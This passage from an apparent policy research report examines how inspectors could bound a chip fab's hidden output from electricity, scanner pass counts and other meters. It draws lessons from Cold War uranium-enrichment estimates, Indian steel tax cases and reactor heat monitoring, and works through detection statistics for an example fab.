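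Testing the year's total can catch more cheating, with fewer false alarms, than testing each month's. Suppose the counters have a random error of 1% a month, and the device reports a failure if the count exceeds the declaration by more than 2%. An honest operator would fail at least one of 12 monthly tests about 24% of the time, and an operator who hid 500 wafers every month would fail at least one about 87% of the time. If the device tested the year's total, the random error would shrink to 0.29% and the limit could drop to 0.58%. The honest operator would then fail about 2% of the time and the cheat about 93%. Inspectors would have to wait a year for this better test. They also could not be allowed to change the limit freely, because ten tests with well-chosen limits would narrow the true count to a thousandth of its original range.

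Both sides would have to trust the box, and the chips inside it might come from the fab under inspection. Cankaya proposes a solution to this problem for data centres. The operator keeps the confidential records and gives inspectors only signed fingerprints of them, which would no longer match if anyone changed a record. Inspectors later pick records at random, and the operator enters them into an isolated computing system that releases only an agreed result. Several processors repeat the calculation, so neither side has to rely on the other's chips. The system would still need physical guarding, and the proposal is a working draft. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest running confidential calculations in a data centre that both sides have verified.

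Baker is fairly optimistic that states would accept such arrangements, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A chipmaker's recipes are a different kind of secret, though, because a competitor could profit from them directly.

### Relying on tool makers

Inspectors most lack knowledge of the coefficients, which tool makers could supply. Tool makers know a machine's top speed, when its software last changed and how little resist or gas it can manage with. Some already bill their customers by use. Tool makers may also hold data that the fab can't see. *Unlocking Equipment Data Potential*, by Park, Viswanath and Fuchigami, describes a new SEMI standard, E190, which divides tool data into data the supplier shares with the fab and data it keeps to itself. A counter that only the supplier can access would be harder for the fab's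 operator to falsify.

Toolmakers want to advertise high speed and low consumption. Exaggerating either would raise the estimated ceiling on a fab's output, which is the safe direction for an error. Electrical ratings are an exception because tools often draw much less power than their design figures, so using those figures could set the ceiling too low.

The main argument against relying on tool data is that inspectors may be unable to get it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing* quotes the head of the data company yieldWerx as saying that fabs give even the most powerful equipment suppliers little or no access to information, especially for deposition and etching. Fabs have traditionally shared tool data for start-up and diagnosis, which doesn't provide a continuous record. Industry guidelines reported by CIOL also call for purging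 all confidential information from a tool at the end of its life, so inspectors would need to take a final reading before then.

Tool makers also have conflicting loyalties. One that reported on its customers might lose them to a competitor that didn't. A domestic supplier answers to the same government as the fab, while a foreign one may answer to a rival government, and the fab would suspect it of spying. Inspectors would therefore do better to ask tool makers for coefficients, such as a tool's top speed or minimum dose, than for readings. They can compare coefficients with other suppliers' claims and their own calibration runs, whereas a monthly count from a supplier's server would need the same seals and signatures as data from any other meter.

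## Inferring hidden output in other industries

Authorities have tried to estimate hidden production in other industries, including Soviet uranium enrichment, Indian steelmaking and research reactors, from inputs or operating data. They could usually measure the input fairly well, but converting it into output introduced most of the uncertainty.

### Electricity and Soviet enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers want about 90%. In the 1950s the Soviet Union raised the share mainly by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a very long series of porous barriers. The pumps ran day and night and used enormous amounts of electricity. The plants were in closed cities, so the CIA tried to estimate their electricity supply from outside. Lowenhaupt explains in *The Decryption of a Picture* that the CIA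 assumed a plant's output was directly proportional to the power it used.

CIA economists estimated how much electricity a region generated and subtracted what ordinary customers used. Subtraction increases the percentage error, as it does with a fab's base load. If a region generates 5,000 megawatts (MW) and ordinary customers use 4,000 MW, the remainder is 1,000 MW. A 5% error in the customers' use is 200 MW, which is 20% of the remainder. The remainder would also include power used by any factory the economists had missed. A report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center (1961) answered a request to look for new industries in part of the Urals that might account for large power flows there.

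Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled Boston's electricity supply, traced the power lines. In August 1958 he found a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals grid. The censor had taped over the names and meters on the wall diagram, but the lines and symbols were visible. Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station by its line connections and worked outwards from there. He matched the generator symbols to numbers in Soviet publications and reports from a British delegation. One Soviet book gave the length of a line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the power station and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant.

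Once he knew the layout, Reeves could calculate how much power the generating stations were sending to the plant. In April 1959 he put it at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the pictures showed his figure was only about 10% too high. He also estimated 150 MW, give or take 30%, for the plutonium site at Kyshtym, but cloud hid that site from the U-2.

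Output was harder to estimate. The unit of enrichment output is the separative work unit (SWU), which reflects both the amount of uranium and how far the plant enriches it. Podvig (2011) estimates in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* that the Verkh Neyvinsk plant could produce 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and that upgrades doubled this by 1962. If the plant drew about 910 MW in 1959, it used about 8 billion kWh that year, or 4,400 to 8,900 kWh per SWU, depending on how far the upgrades had progressed.

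American diffusion plants eventually needed only about 2,500 kWh per SWU. An analyst who applied that figure to the Soviet plant would have overestimated its capacity by a factor of 1.8 to 3.5. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that the Soviets had not been able to copy American plants and had designed their own, so analysts had good reason to be wary of American figures.

The official estimates seem to have done better than that. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of a US intelligence estimate, puts total Soviet production by mid-1961 at the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade U-235. If each plant's capacity grew linearly between the dates Podvig gives, the plants would have produced about 13 million SWU by then, enough for some 60 tonnes at the 211 SWU per kilogram that Podvig's totals imply. By this rough calculation, the US estimate was about a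 quarter too high. It also forecast 285 tonnes by mid-1966, compared with about 180 by the same calculation, but forecasting also requires guessing about future construction.

The estimate came within a quarter of the true figure partly by luck. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that US intelligence said in 1965 that its power figures were reasonably accurate but its assessments of plant efficiency, and therefore of output, were very uncertain. Estimating efficiency reliably would have required detailed knowledge of what happened inside the buildings.

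The method also failed to reveal a change of technology. Gas centrifuges do the same work as diffusion plants with far less electricity. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) advised the White House that a small centrifuge plant would need little power and less than an acre of land. A 1964 US estimate had judged significant Soviet production by centrifuge unlikely, although a pilot plant had been running since 1957. Podvig estimates that a full-scale centrifuge plant added about 40% to capacity at Verkh Neyvinsk between 1964 and 1966. That increase might have been barely detectable from the site's power lines.

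### Metering an enrichment plant by agreement

The United States also proposed electricity metering as part of an arms control agreement. In June 1964 its delegate in Geneva, William Foster, described how inspectors could check that an enrichment plant made only what its owner declared. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Third Meeting* (1964), the inspectors would stay outside the process buildings and measure the electricity going in, the uranium entering the plant, the declared product, and the leftover depleted uranium (tails). Foster said this would be accurate enough to guard against the diversion of significant quantities. The Atomic Energy Commission's letter defines "significant" relative to existing stocks, so the test became easier to pass as stocks grew.

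Inspectors could probably have learned more from the uranium measurements than from the electricity, because enrichment doesn't create or destroy U-235. Suppose 100 tonnes of natural uranium go in, containing 711 kg of U-235, and the tails are 0.30% U-235. The plant must then have made about 458 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, however efficient its pumps were. If the tails were actually 0.31%, it would have made 447 kg, so an error of 0.01 percentage points changes the estimate by 2.4%. The nearest equivalent in a fab is a count of blank wafers going in and of finished, scrapped and test wafers coming out.

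Even this kind of accounting can miss small diversions. Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, describes a 1960 US study that relied on material accounting and surveillance of the process. It judged that the chance of detection was good for diversions above 1% of annual production and poor for those below. Inspectors would have needed nearly 370 staff to have reasonable grounds for suspecting a diversion of 0.5% at the Oak Ridge diffusion plant. The study also warned that an operator might deliberately make the process irregular to mislead them.

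### Electricity and Indian steel

India charged excise duty on steel ingots, so a mill could save tax by hiding some of its output. Tax officials estimated a mill's output by dividing its electricity consumption by a standard number of kWh per tonne, then demanded duty on the difference between the estimate and the declared output.

The leading case concerned R.A. Castings, an ingot maker in northern India. According to the High Court judgment published by Legitquest, officials estimated the company's excess production from its higher electricity use, and the tax commissioner in Meerut confirmed the resulting tax demand and imposed penalties in July 2007. The company won its appeal to the Customs, Excise and Service Tax Appellate Tribunal (CESTAT), and the tax authority then lost in the Allahabad High Court and the Supreme Court. A later CESTAT order cites the case for the rule that an estimate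 from higher electricity use is not enough to prove that a mill secretly sold ingots.

The officials took their standard from a technical opinion by N.K. Batra, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, who gave a range of 555 to 1,046 kWh per tonne. In another case, reported by the legal database Tax Management India, officials used 1,026, apparently because they misread the top of the range. A 2025 tribunal ruling still repeats the wrong number (Tax Management India, 2025). Another Tax Management India report describes officials using 1,000 kWh per tonne, based on trials at a similar factory, Alfa Castings. But a survey of 42 furnaces, cited in the CESTAT order, found that 19 used more than 1,500 kWh per tonne.

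The table applies these figures to an invented mill that uses 10 million kWh in a year and declares 7,000 tonnes.

| kWh per tonne | Implied output (tonnes) | Apparently hidden (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 555 | 18,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,026 | 9,750 | 2,750 |
| 1,046 | 9,560 | 2,560 |
| 1,500 | 6,670 | None |

Officials who chose a number near the top of Batra's range were being careful, because higher consumption per tonne implies less hidden steel. To prove fraud, they had to show that the mill made at least a certain amount, so they needed the highest plausible figure. Inspectors setting a ceiling on output need the lowest, which here is 555. This mill's ceiling would then be 18,000 tonnes, more than two and a half times what it declared.

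The range was too narrow partly because Batra's figures covered only the furnace. In a case summarised by Tax Management India, a company produced an engineer's certificate attributing its higher electricity use to other equipment, and the commissioner then rejected Batra's figures because they left such equipment out. The CESTAT order mentions an auxiliary load of 15–20%, power cuts that shut down the furnace, and rejected ingots. Every furnace in the survey that used more than 1,500 kWh ran mostly on direct reduced iron, which is made from ore and takes more energy to melt than scrap.

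Trials at another factory did not solve the problem. In a case reported by Tax Management India, a manufacturer argued that poor raw material raises consumption even within a single factory, and that consumption at the comparison factory also varied. It added that officials had found no sign of extra raw materials or labour, and no private records of extra output.

Other evidence didn't guarantee success either. In *Commissioner of Central Excise Vs Saravana Alloy Steel Private Limited*, published by TaxGuru, officials supported their electricity calculation with witness statements, invoices, computer data and allegations of unrecorded scrap purchases, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed their appeal. In another case, published on Indian Kanoon, a commissioner assumed that a company had manipulated its meter readings, and the company's lawyer called that assumption baseless.

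Officials kept bringing such cases for years. CESTAT's *Final Order No 71302 / 2018* (2018) concerns a demand for about 65 million rupees that the commissioner had dropped. The demand was based on electricity use and Batra's opinion. A ruling summarised by Tax Management India (2018) treats the electricity question as settled up to the Supreme Court.

These decisions concern what the tax authority could prove. They don't establish how much steel the mills made, so they can't be used to measure the error in the estimates. Treaty inspectors could also act on weaker evidence than a court requires, for example by asking to see more of the fab. But if they accused a state of cheating based on its electricity use alone, they should expect the state to raise all of the steel makers' objections.

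### Heat and plutonium in research reactors

A research reactor can make plutonium because some of the neutrons released by fission (the splitting of uranium atoms) turn uranium-238, the common isotope, into plutonium-239. PNNL, a US national laboratory, says that states have long used heavy-water research reactors to make plutonium. It also says that the IAEA inspects some reactors less than once a year, including ones that produce under 25 MW of heat.

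Inspectors can use an instrument called an advanced thermohydraulic power monitor to follow a reactor between visits. According to the IAEA, it assesses the coolant flow and the heat extracted in order to calculate the reactor's plutonium production, and inspectors can read it remotely. Fishman (2024) describes the underlying calculation for a 5 MW reactor at McMaster University in Canada:

power = mass flow × heat capacity × (outlet temperature − inlet temperature).

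Suppose that 120 kg of water passes through a reactor each second and warms by 10°C. Water's heat capacity is 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so the reactor is producing about 5 MW. If the thermometers are wrong by a combined 0.2°C, the power estimate is wrong by 2%. A 2% error in the flow could bring the total to 4%. If the water warmed by 5°C instead, the thermometers alone would cause a 4% error. The measurement therefore needs careful calibration. Al Anid's 2025 thesis, *The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR*, covers this calibration for one small Canadian reactor, partly because IAEA safeguards depend on knowing the power accurately.

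The next step is to convert heat into plutonium. In any reactor, producing one megawatt-day of heat takes the fission of about a gram of uranium. Each fission of U-235 releases about 2.4 neutrons on average, and one of them has to cause the next fission. That leaves at most 1.4 to make plutonium, or about 1.5 grams per megawatt-day. Real reactors make less because some neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials. A reasonable figure for a reactor that runs on natural uranium is 0.9 grams.

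At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, a 25 MW reactor running all year would make about 8 kg, the quantity the IAEA uses as its threshold for a possible bomb, and at 1.5 grams it would make about 14 kg. The uncertainty about where the neutrons go is therefore much larger than that from a 4% error in the heat, which would add only about half a kilogram to the higher estimate. Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty about the neutrons by examining the fuel and checking whether the operator has put extra uranium around the core to catch them. They also have to make sure all the heat leaves through pipes they meter.

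### How a fab compares

The next table compares these cases with the earlier test that used one year's electricity per layer to predict TSMC's output the next year. The enrichment and reactor rows include the rough calculations above.

| Case | Error in the input | Range of the conversion factor | Error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet enrichment | About 10% | 4,400–8,900 kWh per SWU | About 25% too high by mid-1961 |
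| Indian steel | Small, barring tampering | 555 to over 1,500 kWh per tonne | Never established |
| Research reactor | About 4% | 0.9–1.5 g per megawatt-day | Ceiling up to 1.7 times likely output |
| TSMC, 2021–2025 | Small | 25.9–40.5 kWh per layer | From 8% too low to 46% too high |

Physics ties input to output most closely in a plutonium reactor, because the fissions that supply the neutrons to make plutonium also heat the coolant. Melting steel also takes a minimum amount of energy, a little under 400 kWh per tonne, but real mills use so much more that this minimum gives only a very loose ceiling on output. The physical minimum for a fab's electricity use gives no useful ceiling. Lithography passes are much closer to the reactor case, because a wafer that needs 81 masks can't be finished in 60 passes, however efficient the fab becomes.

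A reactor monitor also has only one product to track. Steel ingots are fairly uniform, but differences in raw material still undermined the standard. Enrichment plants make anything from reactor fuel to bomb material, and SWU are a common measure of the work, much as wafer passes are in a fab, but they don't show what the work was for. By Podvig's figures, about a third of the separative work the Soviet Union had done by the end of 1987 went into fuel for reactors, submarines and exports. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium took about 45 times as much work as a kilogram of fuel for one common type of power reactor, so mistaking the purpose would have mattered a great deal. Inspectors who know a fab's total wafer passes would have the same trouble telling AI chips from phone chips, and a fab may run a hundred designs at once.

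The coefficient had a different source in each case. For the reactor, much of it comes from published constants, and inspectors can check the rest by examining the core. The CIA had to guess the efficiency of plants that no American had entered. Indian officials relied on figures from a professor and another factory, so the steel makers could object that their own furnaces were different. Fab inspectors who borrowed figures from other fabs would face the same objection, and the fivefold spread in Pillai's survey suggests that the operator would often be right. Inspectors could answer it by witnessing a calibration run in the fab itself, but they would need repeated runs to answer the steel makers' other objection, that consumption changes within one factory.

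## A combined bound for one example fab

The errors described so far can add up or partly cancel, so finding out how tightly output can be bounded requires a full calculation. The illustrative calculation below uses ranges from the evidence above where there is any, and assumed ranges elsewhere.

A fab declares that it finishes 50,000 wafers a month and that each needs 20 EUV passes, or one million passes a month. The declaration is true, but the inspectors don't know that, so they want to find the highest output consistent with their measurements.

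### Three levels of access

With basic access, inspectors count the tools and read the electricity and water meters where the supplies enter the site. With metered access, they also have pass counters on every scanner and meters on the other main tool groups. With calibrated access, they have also watched calibration runs and get separate counts for each process and mask.

At every level, the ceiling on the number of wafers N is

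N ≤ (P + U − C) / L.

P is the most EUV passes the scanners could have made. U is the most passes that could have come out of unfinished stock, C is the number of passes that inspectors have confirmed as rework or tests, and L is the fewest passes a wafer needs. The example assumes the following:

- The fab has ten NXE:3800E EUV scanners and 28 DUV scanners, and inspectors have found them all.
- No half-finished wafers enter or leave the fab.
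- Besides the million product passes, the EUV scanners make 20,000 passes a month on rework and 30,000 on test wafers, engineering lots and scrap.
- The counters catch 99% of passes. Inspectors can prove that they catch at least 97%, or 98.5% after a calibration run.
- The fab has room for 150,000 unfinished wafers. Inspectors can measure the yearly change in the passes on them to within 10% of the maximum with metered access, and 2% with calibrated access.
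- Inspectors who can't check the masks allow for 10% fewer passes per wafer than the operator declares.
- The accounts cover a year of twelve 30-day months, and the figures are monthly averages.

| | True value | Basic access | Metered access | Calibrated access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV passes (P) | 1,050,000 | 1,915,000 | 1,072,000 | 1,055,000 |
| Passes from unfinished stock (U) | 0 | 250,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
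| Confirmed rework and tests (C) | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Passes per wafer (L) | 20 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| **Ceiling (wafers)** | 50,000 | 120,300 | 60,900 | 51,000 |
| **Slack (wafers)** | | 70,300 | 10,900 | 1,000 |
| Slack as share of declaration | | 141% | 22% | 2% |
| **Slack (H100-size dies)** | | 4.2 million | 656,000 | 61,000 |

The last row assumes 60 dies on every hidden wafer and ignores yield.

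With basic access, inspectors have to assume that the scanners never stopped, and they need a figure for the scanners' top speed. ASML's highest figure for this model is 230 wafers an hour, but its machines can exceed their specifications. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that ASML reached 185 wafers an hour on an earlier model specified at 160. The same percentage margin would bring the newer model to 266 wafers an hour, the speed used to calculate the 1.915 million passes.

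Real scanners do far less. The best one in the slides by Maas and colleagues averaged just over 2,900 wafers a day for a week, about 75% of its specified speed, and Chen estimated that the average scanner in the field then processed about 900 a day. Applying the 75% figure would cut the basic ceiling to about 94,000 wafers, but inspectors can't safely treat it as a maximum because it was a record in 2022, not a physical limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, the number of EUV scanners at TSMC grew just over tenfold in six years, while the number of wafers it processed on them grew more than thirtyfold. A limit based on the best performance at the start of that period would probably have become too low well before the end.

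Setting L to 18 passes is also a judgement. Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* gives about 19 EUV layers for one version of TSMC's 3 nm process and 20 to 22 for its 2 nm process, so 18 is slightly below the range for recent processes. It would be too high for a fab that could also run a 5 nm process, which needs fewer EUV layers.

Metered access removes the idle time, which cuts the slack from 70,300 wafers to 10,900. Calibrated access removes another 9,900. About 6,100 of those come from confirming that each wafer needs 20 passes, 2,000 from confirming rework and tests, 1,000 from the better stock count and 800 from knowing the counters better.

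Whether 2% is tight enough depends on what the treaty limits. A 2% margin would do little harm to an annual cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which is meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly. But 61,000 dies a month, or about 730,000 a year, is a lot for a secret project.

### Combining the meters

Each of the other meters gives its own ceiling. The next table converts each reading in the way most favourable to a cheating operator, before adding anything for unfinished stock. It assumes a total of 80 lithography passes per wafer, of which 60 are DUV, and reduces these counts by 10% as well.

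| Measurement | Conversion | Ceiling (wafers) |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes | 18 per wafer | 59,500 |
| Photoresist, 8,690 litres | 1.8 ml per pass | 67,100 |
| EUV scanner electricity, 8.35 GWh | 5.1 kWh per pass | 91,000 |
| Number of EUV scanners | 266 wafers an hour | 106,400 |
| Number of DUV scanners | 330 wafers an hour | 123,200 |
| Site electricity, 139 GWh | 14 kWh per layer | 137,700 |
| Tap water, 613,000 m³ | 53 litres per layer | 159,600 |

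ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives the conversion for scanner electricity as 5.5 kWh per wafer pass for the NXE:3800E in 2025, against a target of 5.1. The reading is based on each scanner drawing 1,160 kW around the clock. The site electricity figure uses the rough 2011 survey average, and the water figure allows for a saving as large as the one at TSMC's Fab 14B. Neither figure is a physical minimum, so a very efficient fab could exceed both ceilings.

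If every ceiling is valid, the lowest one is the combined bound. Inspectors should not average them, because the higher ceilings would raise the result above what the fab could have made. In this example, the fab can't have made more than 59,500 wafers, even if its water use alone doesn't rule out 100,000.

But taking the lowest ceiling also favours mistakes, because a wrong assumption can make a ceiling too low, and inspectors are then more likely to pick it. If each of five ceilings has an independent 2% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. To have 95% confidence in the result, inspectors would need about 99% confidence in each ceiling.

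A mistake in a ceiling is sometimes obvious because the ceiling falls well below the declared output. Live in the Future cites a rule, published by ASML in 2018, that one EUV scanner supports about 45,000 wafer starts a month for a single layer. With ten scanners and 20 layers, the fab could then start only 22,500 wafers a month, less than half of the declaration. An operator hiding output has no reason to declare more than it made, so inspectors should suspect the rule before the operator. If the false ceiling were slightly above the declaration, they would have no such warning.

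Inspectors can improve their best estimates by averaging them if the errors are independent. They should weight each estimate by one over the square of its error. Three estimates with errors of 2%, 6% and 10% combine into one with an error of about 1.9%, barely better than the 2% estimate alone. Three with errors of 3% each give a combined error of 1.7%.

Many of a fab's meters share an assumption, however. Suppose inspectors estimate output from EUV passes, DUV passes and photoresist, and the operator has quietly simplified the recipe so that a wafer needs 5% fewer passes of every kind. The fab could make 52,600 wafers while all three estimates stayed at 50,000. The average would have a stated error of 1.7% and a real one of 5%. If *r* is the independent error of each of *n* estimates and *s* is the error they share, the error of the average is

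√(r²/n + s²),

which never falls below *s*. The remedy is a measurement that doesn't depend on passes per wafer, such as a count of finished wafers at the last process step.

Extra meters are most useful when the list of tools is incomplete. A hidden eleventh EUV scanner, used as heavily as the other ten, would let the fab make about 5,250 more wafers a month and exceed the ceiling of 51,000. But the DUV counters would then show a tenth more passes than the declaration implies.

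### A small share hidden for a year

A ceiling allows for the worst case in every input at once. Inspectors can often catch cheating that stays below the ceiling by comparing their best estimate with the declaration month after month, but detection is not certain.

Nuclear inspectors do this with a material balance, which is the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out and the closing stock. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, explains that the system raises an alarm when the balance exceeds two to three times its standard deviation. With a lower threshold, inspectors catch more cheating but also accuse more honest operators. Two studies of reactor monitoring accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. One of them, *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023), also aims to miss no more than 10% of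 real diversions and says that an alarm shouldn't be the only evidence of one.

Suppose the monthly estimate for the example fab has a random error of 2%, or 1,000 wafers, and inspectors choose a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the error is normally distributed, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the declaration, which is 3.3% after one month. The random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of months, so after a year it is 2 ÷ √12, or 0.58%, and the threshold for the yearly mean is 0.95%.

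Hiding 500 wafers every month, or 1%, barely exceeds that threshold. The chance of an alarm is 13% after the first month and 54% over the year. Inspectors would need 35 months of data to raise it to 90%, and by then the operator would have hidden 17,500 wafers, enough for about a million large dies.

This assumes the meters are right on average. Suppose the calibration could also have left a constant bias with a standard deviation of 1%. More data doesn't reduce this bias, so inspectors have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%. The table shows the chance of an alarm in each case.

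| Hidden share | One month, no bias | One year, no bias | One year, possible bias | Unlimited time, possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% (500 wafers) | 13% | 54% | 22% | 26% |
| 2% (1,000 wafers) | 26% | 97% | 54% | 64% |
| 4% (2,000 wafers) | 64% | Over 99% | 97% | 99% |

With a possible bias of this size, inspectors would probably never catch the operator who hides 1%, however long they waited. If they ignored the bias and kept the old threshold, they would accuse an honest operator about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

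The nuclear literature reaches similar conclusions. The other reactor study, *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010), met its target of 95% detection with 5% false alarms only when the detector had no bias and the operator had not deliberately shifted the baseline. A fab operator could shift its baseline by hiding wafers from the first day of monitoring.

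Inspectors also have to estimate the size of the random error from earlier data, as Burr (2016) points out for nuclear inspections. A year of monthly readings would determine that size only to within about 20%. If the true monthly error were 2.4% rather than 2%, the false-alarm rate for the yearly test would be 8.5%.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test is suited to detecting an operator who starts cheating partway through the monitoring period. Each month inspectors add the gap between the estimate and the declaration to a running total, subtract a fixed allowance, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative. They raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies such a test to power and timing data from nuclear facilities, where a higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

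For the example fab, an allowance of 1% and a limit of 8% would produce about one false alarm every 28 years. On average, the test would take just over three months to catch an operator who began hiding 4% of output, eight months for 2% and 27 months for 1%. A constant bias matters less here if inspectors measure the average gap over a period when they are sure of the output, for example because they watched the wafers leave, and subtract it from later gaps.

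They shouldn't simply use the average of past months as that reference. *On the effect of systematic errors in near real time accountancy*, a 1987 conference paper, studied tests that compare each balance with the value predicted from earlier ones. It found that when evaluators knew the size of the systematic error, the tests raised an alarm no sooner with a constant loss than with no loss. When evaluators didn't know the size, and the systematic error was at least as large as the random error, the expected time to an alarm tended towards infinity.

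### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the calibrated ceiling of 51,000 wafers.

| Change | New ceiling | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers might need only 15 EUV passes | 68,000 | 17,000 |
| Nobody measures the unfinished stock | 63,300 | 12,250 |
| The account covers one month, not a year | 53,800 | 2,750 |
| Wafers might need only 19 EUV passes | 53,700 | 2,700 |
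| Inspectors confirm no rework or tests | 53,000 | 2,000 |
| All counters fail for one week in the year | 51,900 | 840 |
| Counters provably catch only 97% of passes | 51,800 | 800 |

Passes per wafer matter most, and the fall to 15 is plausible. Live in the Future reports that TSMC went from roughly 25 EUV layers in the first version of its 3 nm process to about 19 in the next, partly by replacing double exposures with single ones. A proportional cut would take this fab from 20 passes to about 15. The fab could then make 66,700 wafers with its declared million passes, while inspectors who missed the change and kept dividing by 20 would estimate 50,000. Separate pass counts for each mask would reveal the change, because the counts for five masks would stop rising.

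Better counters come last. Once they catch 97% of passes, inspectors would gain more from a careful stock count than from replacing them.

With basic access, the order is different. Unused scanner capacity accounts for about 48,000 of the 70,300 wafers of slack. Proving that the scanners can't exceed 230 wafers an hour would lower the ceiling by 14,400, and confirming 20 passes per wafer would lower it by 12,000. Even with both, the ceiling would be over 95,000.

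### A fab without EUV

A fab that makes advanced chips with DUV scanners alone needs more passes per wafer, and outsiders are less sure of the number. Suppose such a fab has 16 immersion scanners, and its operator declares 20,000 wafers a month with 100 passes each. Inspectors who can't see the masks have to allow for as few as 80 passes, the lowest number they could safely assume for a 7 nm-class chip.

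Tom's Hardware reports in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* that SMIC's multi-patterning takes significantly longer than production with EUV, so the example assumes four months per wafer and 80,000 unfinished wafers. The other percentages are unchanged, and the scanners can run at up to 330 wafers an hour.

| Access | Ceiling (wafers) | Slack (wafers) | Slack as share of declaration | Slack (H100-size dies) |
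|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55,900 | 35,900 | 179% | 2.2 million |
| Metered | 27,600 | 7,600 | 38% | 458,000 |
| Calibrated | 20,400 | 440 | 2.2% | 26,000 |

Metering alone leaves nearly twice as much slack, relative to the declaration, as it did in the EUV fab. Almost all of the difference comes from uncertainty between 80 and 100 passes. Calibration removes that uncertainty, so the final result is about the same as in the EUV fab.

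### A fab declared idle

If an operator declares that a fab has stopped, inspectors only have to find out whether anything ran. They don't need figures for passes per wafer, yield or dose, because any production would contradict the declaration.

The supply meter is enough to verify a shutdown if the fab is cold, with its air conditioning, chillers and tools switched off. The operator would have to restart most of the base load before making any wafers. The EUV fab's base load is about 116 megawatts, or 60% of its normal consumption. The high readiness rating that Barnett and colleagues give to verifying a shutdown seems right for a cold fab.

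Secret production is harder to detect from power use if the fab is kept warm, with its cleanroom clean and its tools ready. An operator may want to do this because restarting them is slow and expensive. The base load then runs all month and uses about 83 GWh. At 20 kWh per additional layer, 500 secret wafers would add 0.8 GWh, or 1%, and a change in the weather could hide that increase.

Even unreliable pass counters would settle the matter. A wafer that needs 20 EUV passes would escape detection only if the sensor missed all 20. If the sensor missed half of all passes at random, the chance of that would be about one in a million. Occasional false counts would also matter little, because one box of 25 such wafers would produce 500 real passes. To hide wafers, an operator would have to disable the sensor or bypass it every time, so it would be sensible to seal the scanners' load ports as well.

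Two exceptions, test wafers and unfinished stock, need their own rules. Tools on standby still need test wafers. If the agreement allowed 1,000 EUV passes a month for this, the operator could instead use those passes to make 50 product wafers, or 3,000 large dies. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the tests or destroying the test wafers. Unfinished wafers that have already had all their EUV passes need only DUV scanners and other tools to finish, so the fab could finish and ship chips while the EUV counters stayed at zero. Inspectors would have to lock up the unfinished wafers when the fab stopped, or put counters on the tools that do the last steps.
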